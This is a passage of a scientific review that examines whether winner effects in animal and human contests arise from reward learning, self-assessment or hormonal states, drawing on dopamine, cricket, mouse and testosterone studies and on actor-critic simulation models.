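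A day's rest seems to be enough to restore the appetite for fighting. Börchers and colleagues trained rats that fought once a day, and the rats attacked sooner on the fourth day than on the first. Some did not attack on the first two days, but all attacked on the third and fourth. They did not attack more often overall or spend more time on aggression. Credit from earlier wins would make the rats attack sooner, but growing familiarity with the arena could also have made them bolder.

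### Whether dopamine acts as a prediction error should

If dopamine carries prediction errors in fights, it should rise after a surprising win and fall after a surprising loss. As wins become predictable, the dopamine response should move from the win to whatever predicts it, as it did with juice in Schultz's monkeys. Research on fighting animals has tested only some of these predictions.

Börchers and colleagues killed some of their rats immediately after a win and measured dopamine turnover in the accumbens. Turnover is the ratio of dopamine's breakdown products to dopamine itself, and roughly indicates how much dopamine the cells have recently released and cleared. It was higher in the winners than in rats that had just been in the empty compartment, with six rats in each group. The increase was about threefold in females, but smaller in males and present in only some of the ratios. Because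 the interaction lasted at least five minutes, this measure cannot distinguish a burst at the moment of victory from a steady rise throughout the encounter, and the presence of another rat could have caused either.

Recordings from live mice are more informative. Dai and Lin report that in their own group's experiments, dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens rose when a mouse attacked and won, and fell when another mouse attacked and beat it. The directions of these changes fit a prediction error, but they also fit a signal that tracks only how good or bad the fight is, regardless of what the animal expected.

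Börchers and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which dopamine in the accumbens rose in dominant rats both during aggression and in places they associated with it. A prediction-error signal should respond to such places because they predict aggression, but a general rise in arousal before a fight could produce the same result. The evidence for prediction error would be stronger if the response to the win itself had shrunk at the same time.

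None of these experiments made the decisive comparison, between a win the animal expected and an equally good win it did not. An experimenter could teach a mouse that one tone precedes a weak opponent and another a strong one, then occasionally swap the opponents. If dopamine carries the prediction error, beating a weak opponent after the "strong" tone should raise it more than beating the same opponent after the "weak" tone. Premise 2 is plausible for a surprising win, but so far the evidence supports little more than the direction of the dopamine signal.

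An experiment on timing also makes it unlikely that the accumbens core reinforces individual attacks. Willmore and colleagues stimulated dopamine fibres there in mice that were being defeated by other mice, and the stimulated mice became more likely to fight back. Stimulation timed to coincide with fighting back worked no better than stimulation at other moments, although it should have if dopamine reinforced the action that came just before it. Dai and Lin take this as evidence that dopamine in this region does not reinforce actions moment by moment, as other research has found it does in the dorsal striatum. Dopamine in the accumbens core may instead change how the animal responds to a particular opponent.

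Dopamine seems to be necessary for a win to change later behaviour. Dai and Lin cite experiments, including Becker and Marler's, in which blocking dopamine receptors prevented the rise in aggression that normally follows a win. These experiments are closer to the argument than the place preference results are, because they concern the after-effects of a win. But they don't show that the necessary signal is a prediction error, and they concern aggression rather than the chance of winning.

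### Novices and experienced fighters

Several experiments on male mice seem at first to show the teaching signal fading, as it did in the staged streak. Kudryavtseva and colleagues gave haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, to mice new to fighting and to mice that had won on each of 20 days. The novices took longer to attack and spent less time attacking, both 30 minutes and 24 hours after the injection. Neither of the two doses significantly affected any measure of aggression in the experienced winners. *Altered Expression of Genes Associated with Major Neurotransmitter Systems*, a paper on mice with repeated wins, reports the same contrast between mice with 2 days of fighting and mice with 20, for both haloperidol and the D1 blocker SCH23390.

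Dai, Lin and colleagues extended this in 2025 by directly boosting or blocking dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies much of the brain's dopamine. According to NYU Langone's *Findings May Shed Light on Waning Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs*, boosting these cells doubled how long novice males (less than three days of fighting experience) attacked, and blocking them kept novices from fighting at all. Neither treatment changed how long experienced males (more than eight days) attacked.

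The researchers also disabled the gene that these cells need to make dopamine. Males that lost dopamine before their first fight never began to attack consistently over eight days of repeated tests, while normal males became more aggressive and stayed that way. Disabling the gene in already experienced males did not change how aggressive they were.

A teaching signal that fades with experience fits some of these results. In an actor-critic learner, removing prediction errors early prevents a preference for attack from forming, while removing them after it has formed leaves it in place. This matches the results of disabling the gene, but not the drugs' effect on novices. Without prediction errors, a learner's preferences can't change, so its next attack should be as likely as before. Yet haloperidol reduced novices' attacks within half an hour. Dopamine must therefore have helped novices carry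 out attacks, in addition to any role it had in learning.

Dai and Lin describe a circuit that could explain this. The lateral septum receives information about other mice from the hippocampus and can release a region of the hypothalamus that promotes attack from inhibition. In a novice, cells in the upper part of the septum inhibit one another so strongly that little of this information gets through. Dopamine weakens the inhibition by acting on D2 receptors, and the mouse attacks. In an experienced fighter, the inhibition is already weak, so the information gets through without dopamine. In line with this, Mahadevia, Saha and colleagues (2021) found in *Dopamine promotes aggression in mice via ventral tegmental area to lateral septum* that activating the dopamine fibres that reach the septum was enough to promote aggression, while activating those that reach the shell of the accumbens was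 not.

Dopamine release in the septum when an intruder was present also fell with experience. This resembles a teaching signal that disappears as wins become expected, but for an experienced fighter the intruder itself may be the first sign of a win. If so, the response to the intruder's arrival should grow with experience, and would shrink only if the mouse had also come to expect the intruder, which is possible after many daily tests.

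The better-supported explanation is therefore that control of attack passes to a circuit that no longer needs dopamine. The change in that circuit could itself be learned from winning. But the residents in these tests usually win, so the experiments do not separate the effects of winning from those of fighting. They also measured how males react to an intruder in their cage, not whether experienced males still find winning rewarding. A male whose attacks no longer depend on dopamine might still press a lever for another fight, and might still need dopamine to do so.

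Dopamine still matters after repeated wins. Haney and colleagues found that low doses of amphetamine made inexperienced male mice more aggressive. After ten fights, a dose as low as 0.1 milligrams per kilogram made them less aggressive, without changing how much they moved. When Serova and Naumenko used a drug to block dopamine production in the brains of nine males that had already won fights, eight attacked less and lost their dominant position. These drugs act throughout the brain, so they may affect aggression through circuits other than the one in the septum. Compared with control mice, mice that win every day also have higher levels of a dopamine breakdown product, or a higher ratio of it to dopamine, in the accumbens and other regions. This would be unexpected if repeated wins had silenced the dopamine system.

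Dai and Lin see a parallel in patients. Nearly 70% of a group of autistic children with severe behavioural problems improved on risperidone, which blocks D2 receptors. In adults with long-standing aggression, such drugs seem to do little beyond sedating them. But the two groups differ in age, diagnosis and many other ways, as well as in their experience of aggression, so the comparison adds little to the evidence from mice.

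### Losing may depend on other cells

The basic learners in the previous section use the same error for wins and losses, changing only its sign. An experiment at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) suggests that mice treat the two less uniformly. In the doctoral thesis *Cholinergic Interneurons of the Dorsomedial Striatum Mediate Winner-Loser Effects on Social Hierarchy*, Hsu (2025) used the tube test, in which two male mice enter a tube from opposite ends and the dominant one pushes its way through. Hsu ranked the mice in each cage by repeated tests, matched them against mice of similar rank from other cages, then ranked them again among their cagemates.

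Dominant mice that lost to an outsider fell in rank in their home cage, and low-ranked mice that beat an outsider rose, according to the article's abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Social Brain* reprints. Opponents recognising a known winner probably does not explain these changes, because the cage mates already knew these animals, and a habit of giving way to the dominant mouse or standing up to the subordinate should have kept the ranks as they were. However, the outcomes of the outside contests were not arranged, and mice of equal rank in different cages may differ in ability.

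Hsu then destroyed the cholinergic interneurons, local cells that release acetylcholine, in the dorsomedial striatum of some mice. Earlier research had linked these cells to flexible behaviour. After the lesion, losing to an outsider lowered the home rank of dominant mice by less than before. OIST's *The loser's brain* reports that the winner effect did not change, and suggests from this difference that the winner effect may be reward-based learning and the loser effect a decision that depends on context. The experiment did not measure reward, so the link between the winner effect and reward is inferred by elimination.

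If the two effects do depend on different cells, evidence that animals learn from losing is not evidence that they learn from winning. This separation would not refute reward learning, since a brain could register positive and negative errors through different cells and use both to adjust the same behaviour. Hsu and colleagues propose that losing changes the activity of these interneurons, and that this alters how connections strengthen or weaken in circuits for decision-making and positive reinforcement.

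There is also a simpler explanation, which is that the lesion may have affected dominant mice differently from subordinate ones, whether they won or lost. The experiment can't rule this out because a top-ranked mouse cannot rise and a bottom-ranked mouse cannot fall, so it measured losing only in dominant mice and winning only in subordinate ones. Measuring how hard each mouse pushes in the tube would avoid this problem, because a top-ranked mouse can still push harder after a win.

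## Credit to the action, belief about one's own strength, or a passing change of state

According to premise 3, a winner becomes more aggressive because the win strengthened the acts that came just before it. There are at least two other possible reasons. The win may have raised the animal's estimate of its own strength, so that it expects to beat the next rival too. Or the fight may have put its body in a temporary state, such as a hormone surge, that makes it fight harder. If either of these explains the winner effect in animals, the effect is no reason to expect winning to make an artificial agent more aggressive if that agent only strengthens its successful actions.

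### How a win changes an estimate of one's own size

Perkes and Laskowski worked out the self-assessment account in a simulation. Each simulated animal has a fixed size between 1 and 100, which stands for everything except effort that helps it win. It can see its opponent's size fairly well but knows its own only vaguely, so it gives each possible size a probability. Before a contest it calculates its chance of winning, on the assumption that both sides will put in an effort of 0.5. It then puts in an effort equal to that chance. Size and effort combine into a score, which Perkes and Laskowski call the wager:

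$$w = 0.7 \times \frac{\text{size}}{100} + 0.3 \times \text{effort}$$

The animal with the lower wager wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{\text{lower}}}{w_{\text{higher}}}\right)^{6.3}$$

This is one half when the wagers are equal and falls quickly as they move apart.

With these formulas, an animal can win more fights by believing it is larger, even if its strength has not changed. Two animals of size 50 that judge their own size correctly each put in an effort of 0.5 and win half the time. If one comes to believe its size is 55, its effort rises to about 0.67 and its chance of winning to 73%.

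After each contest, the animals revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{size } x \mid \text{win}) = \frac{P(\text{win} \mid \text{size } x)\;P(\text{size } x)}{P(\text{win})}$$

A winner multiplies the probability of each size it might be by the chance that an animal of that size would have won, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, an animal might believe that its size is either 40 or 60, with equal probability, so its average estimate is 50. It meets an opponent of size 50, and both put in an effort of 0.5. An animal of size 40 would win 19% of the time, and one of size 60 would win 78% of the time. A win therefore raises the probability that the animal is size 60 from 50% to 80%, and its average estimate from 50 to 56. Beating an opponent of size 60 would raise the estimate to 57, while beating one of size 40 would raise it only to 53.

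The full model, which has a hundred possible sizes, behaves the same way. Perkes and Laskowski staged a win or a loss for simulated animals, then matched them with new opponents of equal size. Earlier winners won more than half of these contests, and earlier losers lost more than half. The winner effect was stronger after a win over a larger opponent. The effects disappeared only when the animals knew their own size perfectly from the start.

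The rise in the estimate shrank quickly as the animals fought more contests, but after 100 contests the early winners' average estimate was still above their true size. It was higher in those that had beaten larger opponents. The modellers could read these estimates directly from the program. When Perkes and Laskowski simulated an experimenter who sees only wins and losses, moderate sample sizes were generally too small to detect the effect after some further contests. Winners may therefore still have a raised estimate of their own size even if an experiment finds no winner effect after a week.

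An animal that overrates itself wins less often than a truly larger animal would with the same effort, so its estimate drifts back down. In the simulations, groups of equally sized animals did not form a stable ranking, even though early wins raised some animals' estimates of themselves.

Fawcett and Johnstone (2010), in *Learning your own strength*, argue that winner and loser effects should change with age and experience. In their model, as Perkes and Laskowski describe it, an animal is either strong or weak and either fights or gives way. Inexperienced animals are very aggressive because they don't yet know which type they are, and a young animal can use what it learns from fighting for the rest of its life. An animal that has come to believe it is weak always gives way, so it learns nothing more about its strength. If it came to that belief through bad luck, it can stay stuck with it,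 much as a reward learner can settle on an action before trying the alternatives properly.

The evidence on age is mixed. Perkes and Laskowski note that young animals are not consistently more aggressive than older ones. *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness*, an experiment on young pigs, fits the related prediction that young animals should learn more from losing than from winning. Pigs that had lost their first contest were more likely to fight less fiercely than before when they faced an opponent that had won its first. But the experimenters compared winners with losers, so they did not test directly which outcome mattered more. *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* reports very little sign of a winner or loser effect at any age.

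### Why surprise cannot decide

Prediction-error learning can produce a larger effect after a win over a larger rival, so this pattern does not by itself show self-assessment. A reward learner that expects less from facing a large rival gets a larger prediction error when it beats one. Perkes and Laskowski accept that a stronger effect after a surprising win would not rule out other mechanisms, but they would count its absence as evidence against their own.

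The order of wins and losses also doesn't distinguish belief about one's own strength from credit to the action. In their model, an animal that loses and then wins ends up with a higher estimate of its own size than one that wins and then loses. The first animal puts in less effort after its loss, and a win with little effort is stronger evidence of size. An actor-critic learner shows the same pattern for a different reason. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the learner's value estimate starts at 0.5, and its critic corrects a fifth of each error. A win followed by a loss gives errors of 0.5 and −0.6, while a loss followed by a win gives −0.5 and 0.6, so the learner that wins last ends up readier to attack.

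Varying prior experience comes closer to separating the accounts. Perkes and Laskowski gave simulated animals up to 50 contests before a staged win, alternating wins over smaller opponents with losses to larger ones. With more contests, the Bayesian animals became more certain of their size, so the staged win changed their behaviour less. A learner with fixed learning rates that treats all opponents alike would not show this decline. The alternating results would keep its value near 0.5, so another win would still produce a prediction error of about 0.5. But a reward learner whose learning rates fall with practice would show the same decline as the Bayesian animals. Experiments that manipulate only how surprising a win is, or how much experience came before it, therefore distinguish poorly between credit and belief.

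### Tests that can separate the accounts

Experiments are more informative when they change what the winner did, how long it waits before the next contest, or what it has to gain, because the accounts then make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms.

| Test | Credit to the act | Self-assessment | Passing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A win without an aggressive act | Little or no effect | Effect, if the rival's retreat is evidence of strength | Effect, if winning triggers the state |
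| Aggression without a win | No effect, unless attacking is itself rewarding | Little effect | Effect, if fighting triggers the state |
| A long wait before the next contest | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect fades |
| A prize that has lost its worth | The animal attacks as before at first | Belief remains, but the animal has less reason to fight | State remains until it wears off |

In the last test, an animal wins food in several fights, and the experimenter then makes the food worthless to it by letting it eat its fill elsewhere. An animal that has stored only a preference for attacking can't take this into account until it wins again and finds the prize disappointing, so its first attack should come as readily as before. An animal that weighs its chance of winning against the value of the prize should attack less readily at once. It should still fight hard over something it wants,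 such as a mate, because its wins have raised its estimate of its own strength.

A win might also change how much the animal values the prize. *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* describes research by Goubault and Décuignière on a parasitic wasp whose females fight over hosts for their eggs. The researchers found a winner effect but no evident loser effect, and proposed that winning had changed how much the wasps valued a host rather than how they judged their own ability. If so, making hosts less valuable should weaken the winner effect.

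### Crickets that win without fighting

Researchers have run several of these tests on crickets. Rillich and Stevenson (2011), in *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*, first confirmed that male field crickets with one win beat inexperienced males in 73% of 49 encounters. They then ran knockout tournaments in which winners met winners. With five minutes between rounds, the median fight lengthened from 6 seconds in the first round to 11 in the third, and almost all third-round fights became all-out grapples. With twenty minutes between rounds, the fights did not get longer or fiercer. Selection of crickets that were always aggressive therefore cannot alone explain the escalation, since those crickets would have fought just as hard after the longer wait.

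To find out which part of winning mattered, Rillich and Stevenson twice paired some inexperienced crickets with a previously defeated rival, which retreated at once. When two of these winners then met each other, they fought for a median of 10 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for inexperienced pairs, and their fights escalated further. Other crickets fought twice, but the experimenters stopped each fight after four seconds, before either side had won. These crickets later fought for a median of 11 seconds, but their fights did not reach significantly higher levels of aggression than those of inexperienced crickets. Winning without a fight therefore raised later aggression at least as much as fighting without a win.

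This is awkward for premise 3, because the crickets that won without fighting had no fight to credit. They had at least approached the rival, so its retreat may have rewarded the approach. That would not explain the effect of the interrupted fights, which had no winner, unless fighting is rewarding in itself. Self-assessment could explain the effect of a rival's retreat, which might raise a cricket's estimate of its own strength, but the cricket should learn very little from four seconds of an undecided fight. A passing state of arousal could follow from either experience.

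Experiences other than winning can make crickets more aggressive. Stevenson and Rillich report that crickets fight two to three times longer after flying for a few minutes while tethered in a stream of air, and that losers recover their aggression within 15 minutes if they fly. Occupying a shelter also restores a loser's aggression, and this effect fades about as quickly as the effect of winning. A tethered cricket has no rival to attack or compare itself with, so neither credit for attacking nor self-assessment readily explains why flying makes it more aggressive.

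All these effects depend on octopamine, which does much of what noradrenaline does in vertebrates. Rillich and Stevenson found that blocking octopamine receptors with a drug abolished the winner effect in crickets, while blocking dopamine receptors left it intact. This contrasts with the evidence that mice need dopamine for a win to make them more aggressive, but reward could still be involved, because octopamine has much of the role in reward in insects that dopamine has in mammals. In honeybees, activating a single octopamine neuron can replace the sugar that normally teaches a bee to respond to a smell. Rillich and Stevenson suspect that crickets find something about winning rewarding.

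The drug results therefore cannot distinguish reward from arousal, and the short duration of the winning effect is better evidence. If the win had strengthened a preference for attacking, that preference should have persisted twenty minutes later, unless crickets forget it unusually fast. The effect of losing lasts for hours in the same species, so crickets can retain the result of a fight. A passing change of state best explains the effect of winning, at least in crickets.

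### Flies that learn to win by losing

Olive fruit flies do not fit the usual pattern. As expected, males that had won even once beat inexperienced males more often than other inexperienced males did. But so did males that had lost twice in a row, and they also fought longer and more fiercely. A single loss had no such effect. Because losses were not assigned at random, the losers were probably weaker fighters on average, which makes their later success more surprising. The same researchers later assigned wins and losses at random in a related species, the Mediterranean fruit fly, and again found that two defeats made males more aggressive and more successful.

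If a loss gives a negative prediction error, it should weaken the attacks that came before it. A loss should also lower a fly's estimate of its own strength, so neither account predicts that losers will improve. Action credit could explain the improvement if attacking were so rewarding that even a lost fight strengthened it, but the researchers found that males improved even if they had lost both contests without physical combat. These males were no more aggressive than inexperienced males but won more often against them.

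The researchers suggest that losers gain information and fight better as a result, although it isn't clear what a fly could learn about fighting from a contest without combat. Olive fruit flies do not injure each other, so a defeat may also be too mild to discourage them. The result shows that more aggression and more wins after a victory are poor evidence of credit for winning unless the experiment also includes animals that fought and lost. It does not show that outcomes are generally unimportant, since the losing rats and crickets described earlier behaved very differently.

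An animal that fights its reflection neither wins nor loses, because the reflection matches every move. In *'Winner effect' without winning*, Dijkstra, Schaafsma and colleagues (2012) let male cichlid fish fight their reflections for 15 minutes, then gave each fish access to a rival of the same size that had faced only black glass. Counting only fights with a fish that had responded to its reflection, the mirror-trained fish won 18 of the 25 decided fights (72%).

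The fish that had attacked the mirror most were no more likely to win the real fight, although action credit would predict that each rewarded attack adds to the effect. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link. The real fight began immediately after the mirror fight, so the fish may still have been aroused. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that a winner effect lasting a day or more might require an actual win.

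### Effects that outlast arousal

Some winner effects do last. Rillich and Stevenson put the duration at about an hour in jumping spiders and two to six days in rodents. *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence on subsequent winner and loser effects* found that a contest still affected fish a month later. The researchers gave each fish a win or a loss, then a month later gave it a second contest with an arranged result and tested it the next day. Across 480 test contests, the second result had more influence on fish that had lost the first contest than on fish that had won it.

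A brief burst of arousal cannot explain an influence that lasts for a month, but a lasting belief about strength or a stored preference could. In the simplest reward learner, an old defeat should not widen the gap between the error from a win and the error from a loss, because that gap is always 1, whatever the learner expected. But the old defeat may have made the fish less certain to attack, and under the softmax formula both wins and losses change behaviour more when the choice is less certain. The result therefore fits either kind of learning.

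### Testosterone as the carrier

Hormones can last longer than arousal, and testosterone is the leading candidate in vertebrates. Male California mice, the species that Oyegbile and Marler studied, release a pulse of it about 45 minutes after winning a fight at home. In *Independent and Additive Contributions of Postvictory Testosterone and Social Experience*, Fuxjager, Oyegbile and Marler (2011) separated the effect of the hormone from that of the win. They castrated 65 males and gave them implants that kept their testosterone steady at a normal level. On three successive days, some of the mice won a staged fight while others were only handled. Half an hour later, each mouse was injected with either testosterone, to imitate the natural pulse, or saline. The day after the third injection, each mouse faced a larger male that had won a fight.

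Mice that had both earlier wins and testosterone won most often, and mice that were only handled and given saline won least often. Mice with only the wins or only the testosterone fell in between and differed significantly from both groups. Winning and testosterone can therefore each produce part of the winner effect on its own, and their effects seem to add up.

The mice that won but received saline are the better evidence for learning, because they won more often the next day without a pulse of testosterone. It remains unclear whether they learned that attacking works or that they were strong. The handled mice given testosterone had no fight to learn from, so their gain must have come from the hormone. The effect was still there a day after the last injection, so the hormone seems to have caused a change that outlasted the pulse.

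Fuxjager and colleagues report that only the mice given testosterone attacked more quickly. Wins without the hormone made attacks more effective, in that each one drew more retreats and freezing from the opponent. Oyegbile and Marler's mice did attack sooner after a staged win, but they could still produce their own testosterone, which may be why. Reward learning could explain the more effective attacks if the mice had learned which moves worked, but this would be a gain in skill rather than the general readiness to attack that premise 3 describes.

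Testosterone does not always play this role. Fuxjager, Montgomery and Marler report that white-footed mice, close relatives of California mice, normally show neither a testosterone surge nor a winner effect after a victory. In male Japanese quail, Hirschenhauser et al. (2013) found that testosterone after a conflict depended on which birds were watching rather than on who won. In *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states*, an animal's hormone levels influenced how much a win or loss changed its behaviour, but winning or losing did not systematically change those levels. Hormones in that experiment therefore do not seem to have carried the effect of one contest over to the next.

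### Rigged wins in people

In people, a win can raise testosterone even when there is no skilled action to credit. *Winning, losing, mood, and testosterone* (1992) describes two experiments in which male students won or lost $5 by chance, and winners had higher testosterone afterwards. Carre and Putnam (2010) showed elite male hockey players a recording of one of their own victories, and the players' testosterone rose by 42% to 44%. A recording of a defeat produced no significant rise. Neither study measured whether the men then became more aggressive or more likely to win.

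Carré, Campbell and colleagues (2013), in *Changes in testosterone mediate the effect of winning on subsequent aggressive behaviour*, also measured aggression. They had 237 students play a boxing or volleyball video game controlled by body movements, and secretly made the computer opponent very easy or very hard to beat. Each student then played for money with a supposed partner, which was really a program that kept stealing the student's points. Students could take points from the partner in return but could not keep them, so the researchers counted taking points as aggression.

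Carré and colleagues found that winners were no more aggressive than losers overall. In men, however, winning raised testosterone relative to losing, and men whose testosterone rose more were more aggressive. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of winning's effect on aggression passed through testosterone, and found a reliable indirect effect in men but none in women.

An indirect effect can exist without an overall effect if something else about winning offsets it. The indirect effect might also be misleading, because Carré and colleagues randomly assigned the wins but not the changes in testosterone. A man's temperament could have affected both how his testosterone responded and how readily he took points. In men, testosterone change and the game's outcome together explained only about 7% of the variation in aggression. A rise in testosterone went with more aggression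 both in men who had won and in men who had lost.

If credit goes to aggressive acts, winning a boxing game should raise aggression more than winning a volleyball game, since only the boxers had thrown punches. Carré and colleagues found no difference. This is only modest evidence against premise 3, because taking points from a stranger differs greatly from throwing a punch, and credit for one may not have carried over to the other.

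People can also improve after a win that involves no aggression. Smith and Dukas (2024), in *Winner and loser effects in humans*, followed their shooting game with a reading test. They gave 166 volunteers easy or difficult passages and told them afterwards that they had scored in the top or bottom tenth. Everyone then read the same moderately difficult passages. Volunteers who had supposedly done well answered more questions correctly, although the effect was small. Greater belief in their own ability or a better mood could explain this. A reward learner might have credited the effort of careful reading, but not an attack. As in the shooting game, there was no neutral group, so discouragement among the volunteers told they had done badly could account for the whole difference.

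The effect was about as large in women as in men, so the testosterone result, which appeared only in men, is a poor general explanation of winner effects in people. A meta-analysis that Smith and Dukas cite also found that testosterone rises more after winning than after losing in both sexes, so the sex difference in Carré and colleagues' experiment may not be typical.

*Winning makes people more aggressive toward the defeated* (Grabmeier, 2012) reports an experiment in which winners were more aggressive towards the people they had beaten than losers were towards the people who had beaten them. This fits a learned preference for attacking easy targets, but it is not a winner effect, because the winners faced the same opponent again rather than someone new.

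### Children whose aggression succeeds

Credit to the action should favour the particular act that succeeded, while a belief in one's strength or a surge of testosterone should encourage many kinds of aggression. Credit is therefore the more likely explanation when one act becomes more common after it works. Patterson, Littman and Bricker looked for this kind of learning in preschool children in *Assertive behavior in children* (1967), treating the victim's response as the reward or punishment. A child who gets a toy by pushing should push again, while a child whose victim hits back should try something else.

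Muta (1976), in *Assertive-Aggressive Behavior in Nursery School Children*, tested this idea on 40 Japanese children between about one and a half and three and a half years old. Over 11 weeks, Muta recorded 2,477 aggressive acts and how victims and teachers responded to them. Muta expected a child whose act succeeded to use it on the same victim next time, and a child whose act failed to change the act, the victim or both. Two of the three groups behaved as predicted. The third, aged one and a half to nearly two and a half, did not. Muta suggests that children may need enough contact with their peers, or enough responsiveness to them, before they learn this way.

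These observations are closer to premise 3 than most of the animal experiments are, because they follow individual acts and their outcomes. But nobody assigned the successes at random. A child who likes pushing and has a timid neighbour will push that neighbour repeatedly and usually succeed, even if the child learns nothing from succeeding. Repeated attacks on the same victim also don't show a winner effect, which requires a new opponent.

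Muta also predicted that children who rarely started fights would begin to start them if others often attacked them and they fought back successfully. Muta followed 11 children who had shown little aggression at first, and all of them fitted the prediction. This is often what people mean when they say that success breeds aggression, but it supports action credit less clearly than it seems to. Credit for hitting back should make a child hit back more readily when attacked. It would lead the child to start fights only if the learning spread from defence to attack, and a child who had discovered that it was strong would do the same.

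An experiment could separate credit to the act from a change in self-assessment or bodily state by controlling which act succeeds. Suppose a trained opponent gives way to one group of animals only when they shove it, and to a second group only when they bite it. Both groups win equally often, so both should have similar gains in confidence and similar hormone surges. If the first group then shoves strangers more and the second bites them more, credit has gone to the act. If shoving and biting increase to the same degree in both groups, a change in self-assessment or bodily state is the better explanation.

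## Whether a win over one opponent changes behaviour toward the next

Premise 4 requires that what an agent learned from beating one rival carries over to a rival it has never met. That depends on how the agent represents its opponents.

### Two ways to store the same wins

Suppose an agent beats rival A twice and then beats rival B once. Every win is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and the value of attacking starts at 0. An agent that tells its rivals apart can keep a separate value for attacking each of them:

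| | Rival A | Rival B | Stranger C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After two wins over A | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| After a win over B | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0 |

An agent that treats every rival as the same situation keeps only one value:

| | Any rival |
|---|---|
| Before any fight | 0 |
| After two wins over A | 0.36 |
| After a win over B | 0.488 |

Both agents collected the same rewards and used the same update rule. If yielding is worth 0 and both agents choose actions by softmax, the agent with separate values attacks stranger C half the time, as it would have before its wins, while the agent with one shared value attacks C 62% of the time. If attacking makes winning more likely, the agent with the shared value shows a winner effect. The agent with separate values does not, so reward learning does not always produce one.

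An agent could also group its rivals by appearance. If it kept one value for small rivals and another for rivals of its own size, wins over small rivals would affect how it treats small strangers but not strangers of its own size. In staged wins, the first opponent is weak and the second is well matched. If reward learning explains the success of Lehner and colleagues' rats, those rats must have treated the weak laboratory rats and the wild-type strangers as at least partly alike.

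Animals seem to use both specific and general information about their rivals. In *How feedback and feed-forward mechanisms link determinants of social dominance*, Dehnen, Arbon and colleagues distinguish winner and loser effects, which should apply to any opponent, from the history of a particular pair. They cite an experiment in which researchers altered the status markings of golden-crowned sparrows. This affected which bird dominated between two strangers, but not between familiar flockmates. The birds apparently judged strangers by their looks and familiar birds by something else, probably past encounters.

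Winning or losing a contest can affect how a crayfish fares against a stranger of a different size. In *Aminergic Control of Social Status in Crayfish Agonistic Encounters*, crayfish faced an unfamiliar, inexperienced opponent the day after a first contest. Small winners beat larger strangers in 16 of 23 pairings, significantly more often than inexperienced small crayfish beat large ones. Large losers beat smaller strangers in only one of 16 pairings. However, the small winners may have been unusually strong to begin with, which could explain part of their later success.

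### A model in which generalisation evolves

The simulation in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* combines separate and shared learning. It uses actor-critic learning and extends a model Olof Leimar published in 2021. Eight individuals of differing fighting ability live in a group, and each pair has ten contests on average over a season, each with many rounds.

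1. Each individual recognises its opponent and gets a noisy reading of the difference between their fighting abilities. About half of the variation in these readings reflects real differences in ability.
2. It works out its preference for attacking, converts this into a probability, and either attacks or submits.
3. An attack earns a fixed reward. If both attack, each also suffers a penalty, which tends to be larger for the weaker individual.
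4. Each individual uses its prediction error to adjust both its predictions and its preferences.

An individual becomes dominant over its opponent when it attacks and the opponent submits five rounds in a row. A contest lasts 10 to 200 rounds.

The preference for attacking has three parts:

$$\text{preference} = f\,\theta_{\text{shared}} + (1-f)\,\theta_{\text{pair}} + c\,\xi$$

$\theta_{\text{shared}}$ changes with every contest the individual fights, while $\theta_{\text{pair}}$ changes only with contests against this opponent. $\xi$ is the reading of relative ability, and $c$ is its weight. The generalisation factor $f$ determines how much learning carries over between opponents. When $f = 0$, the individual behaves like the agent with separate values, and when $f = 1$, it behaves like the agent with one shared value. The critic combines shared and separate predictions in the same way.

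In the model, an individual receives a reward for attacking rather than for winning. Apart from random noise, the penalty when both individuals attack is $e^{-(q_i-q_j)}$, where $q_i$ is the attacker's fighting ability and $q_j$ is its opponent's. Suppose the reward for an attack is 0.95. If the opponent submits, the attacker keeps all of it. If an equally strong opponent fights back, the penalty is 1 and the attacker loses 0.05 overall. If the opponent fights back but is weaker by 0.5, which is one standard deviation of ability in the model, the penalty is 0.61 and the attacker still gains 0.34. Attacking therefore brings a net reward when opponents submit or are clearly weaker, and this is how success strengthens it.

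Natural selection sets the learning traits. Each individual inherits its generalisation factor, actor and critic learning rates, starting preference and prediction, and reward for attacking. It also inherits how strongly it responds to the reading of relative ability and how much it learns from watching other contests. Damage from fighting weakens individuals and can kill them, and part of the survivors' reproduction depends on rank. The modellers ran 2,000 groups at a time for intervals of 5,000 generations, and repeated this at least 100 times for each set of conditions.

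In the model's staged test, individuals faced inexperienced strangers of equal ability. Every individual had the same learning traits, and the penalties depended only on differences in ability, so the winner effect in top-ranked individuals and the stronger loser effect in low-ranked ones could only have come from what they had learned.

The loser effect was strongest when at least half of the group's reproduction did not depend on rank and the top-ranked individual took all the rest. Weak individuals then had little to gain from fighting, and a strong loser effect kept them out of harmful fights.

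This test measures the effect of a whole season of contests, so it cannot show how much a single win contributes or whether the effect grows with successive wins.

### Learning alone or evolved settings

Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, report the learning traits that evolved in a closely related model. They varied whether individuals competed for a share of a fixed group total ("local") or gained offspring according to the resources they acquired ("global"). They also varied whether fighting damage made individuals worse parents. The starting chance of attack below is the evolved starting preference converted to a probability, excluding the effect of the individual's assessment of its opponent.

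| Competition | Damage harms parenting | Generalisation factor | Starting chance of attack | Reward for attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | No | 0.08 | 99.2% | 0.82 |
| Half local | No | 0.09 | 99.3% | 0.93 |
| Local | No | 0.25 | 99.6% | 0.95 |
| Global | Yes | 0.10 | 98.4% | 0.57 |
| Half local | Yes | 0.09 | 99.4% | 0.74 |
| Local | Yes | 0.25 | 99.4% | 0.94 |

Generalisation evolved in all six cases, but the generalisation factor never rose much above 0.25. Suppose an individual starts with a preference of 5 for attacking, and defeats then lower its shared preference by 20. With a factor of 0.25, its preference for attacking a stranger falls to 0, so it attacks half the time. With a factor of 0.08, that preference falls only to 3.4, and it still attacks 97% of the time.

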